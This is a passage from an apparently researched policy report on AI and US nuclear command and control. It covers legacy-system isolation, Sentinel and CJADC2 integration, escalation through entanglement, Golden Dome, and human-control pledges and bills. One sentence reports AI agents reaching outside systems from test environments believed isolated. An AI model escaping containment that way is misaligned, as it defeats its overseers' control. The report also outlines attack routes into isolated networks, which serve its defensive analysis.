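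Officers' trust in conventional AI could carry over to a nuclear warning tool even if the software does not. They learn to trust Maven by using it thousands of times, and nobody can gain that kind of experience with a nuclear warning tool. They may accept the nuclear tool anyway because Maven worked in Iran. But 13,000 airstrikes provide no examples of a nuclear attack on the United States, so even a perfect record in Iran would be almost no help in estimating how often the nuclear tool would raise a false alarm.

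## Whether old equipment or deliberate design keeps nuclear systems isolated

Much American nuclear equipment dates from about the 1970s. Its age makes it hard to add AI tools like Maven and has helped to keep it apart from other networks. The Pentagon is already replacing this equipment. If age is the main reason for the separation, it will disappear with the old equipment, but engineers can build separation into the new systems if the Pentagon requires it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service.

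### The system with the floppy disks

The best-known example is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which the Air Force uses to send emergency action messages, including launch orders, from command centers to its nuclear forces. *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019) compares it to an early instant messenger and notes that Strategic Command has many other old systems for the same job. *60 Minutes* made SACCS famous in 2014 by showing its eight-inch floppy disks.

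Two years later, Congress's auditors listed SACCS among the oldest computer systems in the government. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) describes a network with 175 users that ran on an IBM Series/1 computer. The software was in assembly language, which usually works on only one make of machine, and replacement parts were hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) said the system remained in use because "in short, it still works". According to FedTech (2016), the Pentagon also argued that the old technology isolated the system, and only this second defense would give engineers a reason to isolate its replacement.

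In its fiscal 2016 budget request, however, the Air Force told Congress that some SACCS equipment was beyond repair and that spares could run out. It gave nearly the same warning in its fiscal 2020 request. GAO reported plans to replace the whole system by fiscal 2020 for $60 million, and to replace the floppy disks with new storage by September 2017. The new storage arrived in June 2019, almost two years late, and the Air Force was still developing the full replacement when it wrote the fiscal 2020 request.

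SACCS has also been updated more than its reputation suggests. GAO dates it to 1963, and it became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. But IBM didn't introduce the Series/1 until 1976, so the Air Force must have replaced the central computer at least once. It later replaced the disks with solid-state storage, which gave operators more room for messages and faster responses, according to a spokesman quoted by beSpacific. Four months later, the officer in charge still told reporters that the system had no internet address. The new storage therefore didn't end the system's isolation, although replacing a disk drive is a much smaller change than replacing a network.

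### What makes it hard to reach

That officer was Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that maintains SACCS. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said, adding that "it's the age that provides that security". An IP address is the number other computers use to find a machine on the internet. Most remote attacks begin with software that tries many of these addresses and looks for programs with known weaknesses. A machine that uses no internet protocols won't respond, so an attacker would first have to find another machine that communicates with it.

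Physical connections also make these systems harder to break into. Doffman (2019) describes the Minuteman silos as linked by "endless secure cabling", so an intruder would have to dig up a cable or get inside a guarded building. According to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*, someone trying to break into SACCS would probably have to be at the machine.

Few people who gained access to such an old system would know how to use it. The Air Force trains most of its computer staff on modern equipment, and few programmers still write assembly language for an IBM Series/1. A foreign intelligence service could train some, perhaps on a machine bought from a collector, but an ordinary criminal would have no reason to learn. An AI system that had learned mainly from modern software would face the same obstacle, though a weaker one because it might be able to work from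 old manuals.

### Why that is weak evidence of security

These obstacles protect against strangers coming in over the internet, but much less against people with legitimate access, such as technicians who connect test equipment or load new software. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was probably carried on removable drives to computers with no internet connection. Scarce parts make this problem worse. When a manufacturer stops making a component, the military has to buy from whoever still has one or build a substitute, and either could be compromised.

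Missile crews also depend on radio. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Navy's E-6B aircraft serves as an airborne launch control system for STRATCOM, so its crew could launch ICBMs by radio if the underground launch centers were out of action. Any receiver has to process signals before it can reject false ones, and a flaw in that processing can let an attacker into the system without a cable. Encryption makes such an attack very difficult, whether the equipment is old or new.

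Old software can contain flaws that nobody has found because hardly anyone has looked. Programmers wrote it before modern security testing existed, and manufacturers stop issuing fixes for machines they no longer sell. Operators may hesitate to test such equipment aggressively because they might be unable to repair what they break. Isolated systems can also fail without an outside attack. In 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm at NORAD, whose computers were not connected to the internet.

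Doffman writes that SACCS had been free of breaches for decades. That is reassuring only to the extent that operators would have noticed a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance of a secret intrusion over some period and that operators would have noticed one intrusion in ten. If they noticed nothing, the chance that one happened falls only to about 18%. If they would have noticed nine in ten and still noticed nothing, it falls to about 2%. Old systems with little monitoring are closer to the first case.

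Rossi himself didn't expect the protection of age to last. Oakes, in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, quotes him warning that it is "dangerous to assume" the squadron could operate "new commercial-based systems" in the same way as the old one. The Air Force planned a center to watch the network constantly for attacks. It was thus preparing to replace a system that was hard to reach with one that staff would actively defend. This is good evidence that part of the old isolation was accidental, since a commander who regarded isolation as a requirement would presumably have explained how the new system would keep it. (He may have had classified reasons to say less.)

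SACCS was also never isolated from conventional forces. Oakes says it carries both nuclear and conventional messages, including targeting information, and non-nuclear units use it daily.

### From Minuteman III to Sentinel

The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years, and the Air Force plans to replace it with a new ICBM called Sentinel. General Stephen Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in April that 98% of the Minutemen are still ready for their mission, but that 410 separate problems with aging parts could reduce that number (Davis, 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). The command is also running short of the assemblies it needs for test launches.

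Hays writes that this replacement brings speed and resilience to NC3 as a whole, but also weaknesses in cyberspace and supply chains that analog equipment did not have or had in a different form. For the missiles, it is only partly the move from analog to digital that people often describe, because Minutemen have carried digital computers since the 1960s. These older computers do a few fixed jobs and exchange little data. Newer ones can do many jobs, accept new software easily and share data with each other, which makes them both more useful and easier to misuse.

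Davis told the senators that the Air Force is planning new command centers at all three missile bases and new underground utility corridors, which will carry modern cable to the silos. Optical fiber can carry far more data than the old copper lines, so maintenance staff could receive detailed data on a missile's condition and spot a failing part from the base. That would save many long drives to remote silos. It could also create a path between the missile and an office computer, unless engineers ensured that data could travel only outward from the missile. Davis didn't explain which computers would exchange data, so outsiders can't tell how the Air Force has handled this.

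He was clearer about links elsewhere in the command. The Air Force has finished updating the terminals through which ICBM crews receive emergency orders and is already planning replacements that will connect to future satellites. It is also developing a digital communications network that doesn't depend on space, and merging several old mission-planning systems into one tool that staff can use together in real time. Running separate programs in separate offices may have been inefficient, but it also kept errors from spreading easily between them and intruders from moving easily from one to another. Davis's command also uses machine learning to watch for intrusions, as other parts of NC3 plan to do.

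Thomas Bussiere, the general who held Davis's job before him, called the cyber threat to modernized NC3 "probably the largest concern" in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. He also credited a "digital backbone" with making upgrades easier. The two points are connected because a system that accepts upgrades quickly has a well-used route for new software, which an attacker who controlled it could also use.

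### What certifiers and Congress require

Sentinel has to satisfy two kinds of reviewer. Nuclear certifiers look for anything that could cause an accidental or unauthorized launch or detonation. They review far more than missiles and warheads. Davis counts the certification of a new truck for carrying missile payloads as a major milestone, and a recent review of his command's certified equipment covered more than 4,200 items. The second kind of reviewer is a specialist, independent of the developer, who checks the code of critical software for the Air Force.

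Cybersecurity staff worry about an opponent who will look for whatever the designers overlooked. Davis promises to make security part of the design from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack and to organize its cyber defenses around actual threats. A 2021 law also ordered an independent "failsafe" review of how a cyberattack or other fault could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent nuclear use.

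Cybersecurity review and certification can conflict, because security flaws need to be corrected quickly but certifiers need to know exactly what is installed. If a manufacturer issued one correction a month and certifiers took six months to approve each, the missile system would always be about six corrections behind. Engineers can reduce the problem by using less software and by keeping the critical parts separate from the parts that change often.

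None of the laws on the Congressional Research Service's list requires technical separation. They oblige the Pentagon to assess and defend its connections, which it could do while adding more of them. Classified rules for Sentinel may be stricter, but judging by the public requirements, a commander who wanted to link Sentinel to another network would have to show that the link was safe and wouldn't face a general ban.

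### How long the old systems must run

Davis gave the senators no date for the first Sentinels. The Air Force approved revised requirements for the missile in March 2025, and that October it decided to introduce the system in stages. The first version must be fully certified, and later ones will add capabilities until the missile meets every requirement. The Air Force handed one silo in Wyoming to the Sentinel team in 2025 and planned to begin the first major construction, a trial of the utility corridors, in the summer of 2026. The Air Force had once expected to retire the last Minuteman III in 2036, but by 2025 it was considering keeping some until 2050.

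Introducing the missile in stages gives certifiers several chances to refuse a new connection. But once the first version is deployed, each later connection will come up for review as a modest upgrade to a system that has already passed certification, which is how separation ends in the erosion forecast.

The aircraft and satellites that carry nuclear orders are on similar schedules, and most of the old equipment has to last well into the 2030s or has no public retirement date.

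| Old system | Planned successor | How long the old one must last |
|---|---|---|
| SACCS | Full replacement, once due in fiscal 2020 | Until 2030, in GAO's 2016 profile |
| Minuteman III | Sentinel | Until the transition ends, for which Davis gave no date |
| E-4B, a flying command center for the president | E-4C | Until the E-4C is fully operational |
| E-6B, which relays orders to submarines | E-130J | Until fiscal 2038, after upgrades |
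| AEHF communications satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | No date in the Congressional Research Service's account |

While it waits for new equipment, the Air Force has only four E-4Bs, and Davis reports that it has taken parts for them from a retired NASA 747. New and old systems will also have to work side by side for years, so engineers will need equipment that translates between them. That equipment is an obvious place to attack because it connects to both.

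Modernization doesn't always add connections. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can remotely launch ICBMs. Its replacement, the E-130J, will only relay the submarine orders, and the Pentagon is still studying what to do about airborne launch control. If it gives that job to a different aircraft, it will have separated two nuclear jobs that a single crew now does.

There is also pressure to make nuclear systems less isolated. In May 2026, a House subcommittee asked for a briefing on combining several companies' satellite services for "no-fail missions", including aircraft used for NC3. Its report language, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, says that the special constraints of an aircraft or mission should not lead to "stovepiped" communications, meaning channels that serve only one user. The proposal makes sense for the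 "always" half of the always/never requirement, because if an enemy jams one company's satellites, a message can go through another's. But each added service brings its own equipment and software, and people who want nuclear systems isolated want something very like the stovepiped channels the subcommittee wants to avoid.

### Building isolation on purpose

Engineers have several ways to replace the protection that old equipment provided by accident. One is a link that physically can't carry data backward. A typical version, called a data diode, has only a light source at the sending end of an optical fiber and only a light detector at the receiving end, so no software error can reverse the flow. A silo could send maintenance data through such a link without letting anyone at the base send anything back.

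The sender on a one-way link can't tell whether a message arrived, so it has to repeat important ones. If a link randomly loses 1% of messages, sending each message three times reduces the loss to one in a million, but a cut fiber would lose all three copies. A link that only carries data inward lets a warning center receive intelligence without leaking secrets, but false intelligence can still enter. Launch orders also have to travel inward, so a one-way link can't protect launch crews from a forged order.

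Separate networks limit how far an intruder can spread. If the roughly 250 systems in NC3 all shared one network, 31,125 pairs of systems could contact each other. Dividing them into ten separate networks of 25 would reduce that to 3,000. The Pentagon would need some links between the ten networks, so the real reduction would be smaller, and each link would need guarding. Giving each network its own cables costs more than dividing a shared network with software, but it removes the risk that a software mistake reconnects them.

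Very simple software is the best protection for equipment that must accept orders. A program that examines only 20 bits, each a 0 or a 1, has about a million possible inputs, and engineers can test them all in a moment. With 100 bits, a computer making a billion tests a second would need about 40 trillion years. For a program like that, engineers have to prove mathematically that it follows its specification, which is practical for short programs and extremely hard for long ones. The proof also won't catch errors in the specification itself. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because there is no complete specification of what it should do with every possible input. If the Pentagon required that kind of proof for any software that handles a launch order, it would keep such models out of that step without a separate rule about AI.

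All of these methods can fail if someone connects a laptop for maintenance and forgets to remove it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems from test environments the companies believed were isolated. Design drawings show only what engineers meant to build, so engineers have to attack a nuclear system to test whether it is isolated, and repeat the test after every upgrade.

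If the erosion forecast is right, physical barriers have another advantage because they are harder to remove than software ones. An administrator can open a path through a firewall, a program that filters traffic, in a few minutes and may leave it open after the urgent job is done. Replacing a one-way link with a two-way one takes new hardware, a site visit and, in a nuclear system, recertification. A determined government could still do it, but it would be hard to do by accident or without several people's approval.

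## Whether joint networks are connecting nuclear and conventional command

One-way links and separate networks can keep a nuclear system isolated, but the Pentagon has spent years trying to remove that kind of isolation from its conventional forces. The effort, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to let all the services and US allies share data so that commanders can decide faster. Its public strategy also lists integration with NC3. Little will change if that means only that nuclear and conventional forces will share some satellites. But if they come to rely on the same software and the same picture of events, an error made in a conventional war could affect a nuclear decision.

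### What exists so far

CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide what the services buy, not a single network. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a congressional audit, describes how analysts in an operations center read several displays and then type what they see into another system, which the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 would address this problem by having software combine the data. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025.

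The original goal was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 a Pentagon team issued a more modest list of 12 functions, such as tracking targets continuously and sharing data with allies. One is to generate possible courses of action and select the best.

In practice, each military department and most combatant commands have their own separate projects. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has also run 12 experiments that join existing systems using live data. One result lets planners see immediately whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. CENTCOM says another lets it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. But GAO found no framework for guiding these investments or measuring progress, and officials at several commands could not explain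 how their projects contributed to CJADC2. In July 2026, 15 months after the audit, GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open.

The auditors listed the Nuclear Command and Control System in a table of efforts that might help CJADC2, but wrote that the extent of these efforts' contribution "is not clear". This is weak evidence of a connection. The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) covered information sharing with allies, not the nuclear part of the plan.

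### What officials have said about NC3

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into five lines of effort. The nuclear one is covered in a single sentence, which says the department will "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command "where appropriate". Janes reported that the classified version would explain how the approach applied to nuclear command systems. Outsiders therefore know that the Pentagon intends some integration, but not which integration it considers appropriate.

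Senior officers have said more directly that the two systems overlap. In February 2020, Breaking Defense (2020) asked General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of STRATCOM, whether NC3 would shape the new conventional system or the other way around. "The answer is yes," he said, and called the two "intertwined". Admiral Charles Richard, Hyten's successor at STRATCOM, told senators in 2022 that a "great extent" of overlap was necessary, according to C4ISRNET. He said the military did not always try to keep nuclear and conventional command apart: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that."

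Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who handled nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, remembered it differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an interviewer that the nuclear system was completely separate from the conventional one when he was a lieutenant. Richard's account fits the evidence better. SACCS carries both nuclear and conventional messages, and in 1991 satellites built to watch for Soviet ICBMs detected Iraqi Scud missiles. Gebara may have meant only the equipment that bomber and missile crews used.

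General Cotton's October 2024 remark is harder to interpret. Kimball quotes him as seeing potential in AI "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", and writes that the Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems too. But "capabilities" could mean weapons and war plans rather than command systems. Correll used nearly the same phrase in written answers to senators when discussing revisions to plans and operations. He also wanted conventional hypersonic weapons so that planners could strike distant, urgent targets without using nuclear weapons.

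Integrated planning could make nuclear war less likely, because a president who sees nuclear and conventional options together might choose a conventional one. But planners who have to compare the options will want one tool for both, so integrated planning can lead to shared software even if nobody intends to join the networks.

By 2026 outside specialists disagreed about how closely nuclear and conventional command should be connected. Hays wrote in January that NC3 modernization had to align with CJADC2, but that the Pentagon must not let other modernization goals dilute the safety and control of nuclear weapons. Kimball, speaking in July, treated the integration itself as a danger.

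### What the two kinds of force share

Much of the disagreement comes from using "integration" for several different things.

| What they share | What that means | Public evidence for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both use reports from the same sensors | Well documented for warning satellites and radars |
| Transport | The same satellites, radios or cables carry messages for both | Well documented for AEHF satellites and SACCS |
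| Software | The same program processes information for both | Partly documented, with little detail about nuclear tasks |
| Authority to order a strike | The same people or procedure can order either kind | None below the president |

STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the missile warning and attack assessment system, but according to the senators' questions to Correll, Space Command now runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensor data. Space Command also plans missile defense across regions, so one organization supplies data for both nuclear warning and missile defense. Correll wants to add "non-traditional" sensors, which were not designed for nuclear warning, to the warning system. He thinks they would make warnings more accurate at low cost.

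There is less evidence on software. GAO lists a STRATCOM project called Global Data Integration, which provides data, analytics and communications as a service to other commands and the military departments. The nuclear command therefore provides services to conventional forces and may also receive them. Officials also told GAO that they feared becoming dependent on one contractor's AI software, which the Pentagon's digital office was using in its experiments. If nuclear planners adopted the same software, a bad update could disrupt nuclear and conventional planning at the same time.

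Shared authority would be the most serious change, but no public document describes it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that one part of STRATCOM, at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, is responsible for delivering both nuclear and conventional strikes. The staff there still need an order from the president to carry out a nuclear strike.

The Department of Defense strategy says AI will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that take effect when a certain event occurs. Such permissions may be sensible for jamming a radar, but extending them to nuclear weapons would be dangerous and would resemble the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The strategy doesn't suggest doing this, and it emphasizes mission command, which doesn't apply to nuclear weapons.

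### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

Sharing can be dangerous even if every computer works properly. James Acton, the physicist who studied the HTV-2's test flights, set out the reasons in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same sensors, satellites, networks or bases. His argument has five steps:

1. The same satellites and radars support conventional operations and warn of nuclear attack.
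2. In a conventional war, an enemy therefore has a good military reason to attack them.
3. Losing them makes it harder to detect a nuclear strike or to order retaliation, whatever the enemy intended.
4. The damage alone doesn't reveal what the enemy intended.
5. Fear of the worse possibility pushes the state that lost them toward nuclear use.

Acton describes three ways the last step could happen. Leaders could misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. They could fear losing the ability to retaliate and decide to fire while they still had it. Or, if they planned to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles or shooting them down, they could conclude that they must act before they lose the sensors they would need.

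Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons. An American infrared satellite detects Chinese missiles as they take off toward US bases and ships, and its data helps defenders shoot some down. China blinds the satellite with a laser so that more of its missiles get through. The same satellite was watching China's nuclear ICBM silos in the west of the country. Officers at STRATCOM now have a gap in their warning, and they know that a country would want to cause such a gap just before a nuclear first strike.

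American officers might put nuclear bombers on alert and send them to more airfields, while their colleagues in the Pacific might ask to strike a laser on the Chinese mainland. If both happened, Chinese leaders would see American nuclear bombers dispersing as American missiles hit military sites deep inside China. Both governments would have acted for conventional or defensive reasons, but each would have given the other grounds to fear a nuclear attack.

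It matters how strongly the officers should suspect nuclear preparations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that China is planning a first strike. If it is, there is a 90% chance it will attack the satellite. If it is fighting only a conventional war, the chance is 30% for a shared satellite but 1% for one used only for nuclear warning.

| Type of satellite | Chance that China attacks it | Chance of a planned first strike, given an attack |
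|---|---|---|
| Shared | 30% | About 1 in 330 |
| Nuclear warning only | 1% | About 1 in 12 |

An attack on a shared satellite is much weaker evidence of nuclear intentions, because it has an obvious non-nuclear explanation. Misreading is therefore a smaller danger than it first appears, if officials reason calmly. But attacks on shared satellites would be about 30 times as common, and each would leave the United States partly blind during a war with a nuclear power. Acton's other two routes don't require anyone to misjudge the enemy's purpose.

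American policy adds to the danger. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said the United States might consider a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on warning and command systems. That threat might deter China from attacking the satellite, but it would also make a conventional attack on it more likely to end in nuclear war.

Some of the ambiguity is deliberate. Correll told senators that American forces should offer "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". An enemy who can't tell which weapons are nuclear has more to worry about, which may help deterrence. In a war, the same uncertainty could lead that enemy to treat a conventional attack as a nuclear one.

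The United States can reduce entanglement by buying separate equipment for nuclear and conventional forces. The Space Force has planned to do this for communications, with new satellites for nuclear forces and different ones for most of the conventional users who now share the AEHF satellites. If it carries out that plan, modernization will have made the two kinds of force more separate, contrary to the forecast that their separation would erode.

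### Golden Dome

Missile defense creates a stronger reason to combine the data. The January 2025 executive order behind Golden Dome called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning. A solid-fuel ICBM burns for about three minutes, and in Blair's timeline a satellite takes about one minute to detect it. An interceptor that averages 4 km per second can cover 480 km in the remaining two minutes. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor can cover only 360 km. The area it can protect falls by 44%, so the Pentagon would need nearly 80% more interceptors for the same coverage.

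This pressure for speed is unusually hard to relieve. A government that wants such a defense can't gain time by hiding its forces, and it has to either automate most of the process or buy many more interceptors. Intercepting missiles midway through their flight would give people more time, but they would still need software to sort warheads from decoys.

Golden Dome is also closely tied to nuclear warning. Correll wrote that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on its "critical requirements", including the warning and attack assessment system. His answers also list Golden Dome under nuclear operations, next to missile warning and NC3 modernization. The officials designing it work with STRATCOM on its architecture. These answers don't show which computers will exchange data, but they make shared sensors very likely.

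A missile defense and a nuclear warning system should treat the same evidence differently. During a war, it might be reasonable to fire an interceptor at an object with a 10% chance of being a warhead, because a wasted interceptor costs far less than a city. A 10% chance would be a terrible basis for launching ICBMs. (In peacetime the defense would need to be more careful too, since shooting down a Russian space launch by mistake could cause a crisis of its own.)

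The president could mistake the defense's decision to fire for independent evidence of an attack. In the earlier example with invented numbers, faulty intelligence and a satellite signal together raised the chance of a real attack to about one in 11. Suppose an officer then hears that Golden Dome has opened fire and counts this as a second, equally strong signal. The officer would put the chance at 99%. But if Golden Dome was reacting to the same satellite signal, its firing adds no new evidence, and the chance is still about one in 11.

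However, the executive order's stated aims include guaranteeing a second-strike capability. A defense that protected silos and leaders would reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a president who expected most of the first missiles to fail could wait to see whether any landed. That benefit depends on the defense working against a large attack, which nobody has shown it can do. It would also disappear if officers treated the defense's reaction as proof that an attack was real.

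### Old sharing and one-way gateways

Supporters of integration can answer that none of this sharing is new. American warning satellites have served both missions for decades, and no nuclear war has resulted. One-way gateways could also send warning data to missile defenders without giving anyone on the conventional side access to the network it comes from.

The historical part of this answer is weaker than it sounds. Since these satellites went into service, the United States has not fought an enemy that could seriously damage them, so Acton's argument is untested. China and Russia now have weapons that could do so. CJADC2 would also expand sharing from a few fixed systems with known users to many programs that exchange data and change often.

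The gateways would help only while data flowed outward. Correll's plan to add non-traditional sensors needs data to flow inward, which could let in false reports. The gateways also would not protect satellites from lasers.

The harder problem is false information, which can do harm without a path to the launch systems. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering" number of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise, or could do so. He thinks the lines between nuclear and conventional systems are even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. If a joint program wrongly labeled a group of Chinese conventional missile launchers as nuclear, commanders in the Pacific, intelligence analysts and STRATCOM's staff would all see the same wrong label. Under the old system, separate offices might have disagreed about the launchers,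 and someone might have noticed the error.

A shared picture can also help people catch mistakes, because more of them can compare it with what they know. But once warning officers have a combined display that is easier to read, it could replace the direct sensor feeds that showed the 1979 attack warning was false. Keeping both would cost money every year, and the direct feeds would seem redundant most of the time.

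Kimball also warns that an intrusion into a conventional command network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal if the two were integrated. This is a digital version of Acton's argument, and it is quite plausible because a spy and a saboteur may use the same methods to get in. Kimball also fears that misconfigured conventional software could cause the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. That is much less likely, because the software would have to produce valid codes and get past the crews who check them, unless the Pentagon had removed those safeguards.

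### Failed integration as an accidental barrier

For now, the Pentagon's difficulty connecting many of these systems may be the strongest barrier between them. GAO found that weapons often can't exchange data because each service wrote its own requirements and contractors used proprietary designs. Command data tends to be highly classified, and different levels of classification can require different networks. Officials told GAO that moving data between levels caused some of the longest delays, and that they knew of nobody working on the problem. Intelligence agencies often don't share their data with the wider Pentagon. The digital office has dropped the idea of a single department-wide repository or integration layer.

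Swivel-chair analysis, in which an analyst reads one screen and types into another, resembles the human link that Klare and Liang want between warning and launch authority. It already puts a person between systems, though only by accident. This stops malicious code, which can't travel through a keyboard, but does much less against false information, since a busy analyst will usually copy whatever the screen shows.

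Accidental barriers like these are unreliable, because the Pentagon regards each one as a defect and is paying to remove it. They also don't stop commands from building their own connections. GAO complained that the services and commands were pursuing projects "largely in isolation", so there may be many local links that no central office has examined together, which is the situation the erosion forecast depends on.

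The nuclear side has a stronger check on new connections than the conventional side. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center sets requirements and engineering standards for nuclear command systems, and Correll promised senators rigorous oversight of certification and end-to-end testing. If STRATCOM and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go up to the deputy secretary of defense, so someone has the standing to refuse a connection from CJADC2. But the center can't buy equipment, and Correll didn't think it should, so it depends on the services to build what it requires. It has also recently "streamlined" its staff, at a time when the services are replacing much of the equipment it oversees. The Pentagon intends to re-evaluate the staffing change within two years.

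## Whether pledges and laws on human control bind

Whether anyone refuses a risky connection depends partly on what the rules forbid. Since 2022 several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 a US Senate committee voted to put a version of that promise into law. Nearly all of these texts keep people in control of the final decision, but only some cover the warning, planning and transmission involved, where AI is more likely to spread. None gives countries a way to check each other's compliance.

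### The promises since 2022

Kimball collected most of the official wording in July 2026. The table gives the parts that matter most.

| Commitment | Who made it | What must stay human | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | "Critical" is undefined |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States and other endorsing states | Nothing specifically nuclear in the published version | The nuclear sentence in the draft |
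| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 governments, including the United States | Nearly the same as in 2022 | China didn't endorse it |
| Biden-Xi meeting, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, planning and transmission |
| US defense law for 2025, section 1638 | United States | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | The information behind those decisions |
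| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | It only urges |
| Report to treaty conference, 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgment | Names no tasks |
| Report to treaty conference, 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions | One person might be enough |

The 2022 paper has the broadest wording of any promise by nuclear states, but the three governments introduced it as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account it did not change their policy.

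In 2023 the State Department tried to get other countries to endorse the same sentence, with "should" in place of "will", in a political declaration on military AI. The published version omits it. Many of the governments Washington wanted as supporters have no nuclear weapons, and some may have disliked a text that treated nuclear use as legitimate. Kimball adds that diplomacy over the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration.

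The sentence reappeared in September 2024 in the blueprint from a Seoul summit on responsible military AI. China attended the summit but didn't endorse the blueprint. That November, Xi agreed with Biden on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers much less than the blueprint's sentence. China may have had other objections to the blueprint, since it dealt with military AI in general, but it has accepted only the narrower wording. Nobody signed anything at the Biden-Xi meeting. Each government published its own summary, and Biden left office two months later.

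The Biden-Xi wording covers much less than the 2022 wording. Under it, software could judge that an attack was real, prepare and rank the strike options, and tell the president which to choose, as long as the president made the choice. The 2022 wording also covers the warning teams' report at minute four in Blair's timeline, the STRATCOM commander's briefing and the message to the launch crews, because each of these informs the decision or executes it. But a government could still deny that an intelligence summary written by a language model was "critical", or argue that an analyst who watches software sort signals is "involved".

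In the UN resolution, the General Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which command systems that use AI stay under human control and never "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use. The resolution is one of the broadest texts, because it covers whole systems and asks governments to put the principle into practice. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it has little legal force. A nuclear state would have taken on no legal duty by voting for it, and could still adopt the policy after voting against it. If "nuclear-weapon States" is used as in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the request leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

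Russia and the United States repeated their positions in reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. Russia called the decisive role of human judgment an "immutable constant". This describes a practice more than it promises one, and it would fit Perimeter, in which officers take the last step. The United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised one for "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. The older wording requires a person at every critical step, while the newer wording could be read as requiring only one person somewhere in the process. The change may be only editorial. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, so nobody had to settle what either government meant.

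### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties tried to go further than these statements. They proposed a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill didn't become law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up part of the idea in June 2026. Its version of the annual defense bill would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association, which reads this as a categorical ban. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is less clear. It reports that the bill restricts the use of AI for nuclear launch and for lethal force, and quotes a condition about "appropriate levels of human judgment"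 that might apply to both or only to lethal force. If it applies to both, the nuclear ban would be much weaker, because the phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, in which the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels".

Two senators proposed broader nuclear clauses that month. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. It would still allow AI for cybersecurity, the use that has progressed furthest in NC3. However, another part of the bill lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that a senior official must approve in writing before deployment. The ban would leave no such nuclear uses to approve, but if a later Congress repealed only the ban, the procedure for approving them would already exist.

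Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* comes closest to the 2022 wording. It would forbid any use of AI that removes a human from the chain of decision-making for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It would also apply to intelligence analysis, planning and unintended results. Its weakness is that it exempts autonomous cyber tools and unarmed platforms. A warning satellite is arguably an unarmed platform, so the bill might exempt some of the equipment used to inform the president's decisions.

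The four wordings treat possible uses of AI very differently. The entries below are interpretations of short passages, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

| Use of AI | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Three-power paper, 2022 | Senate committee, 2026 | Gillibrand, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching without a human order | Ruled out | Ruled out | Banned | Banned |
| Selecting nuclear targets | Allowed | People must control it | Allowed | Banned |
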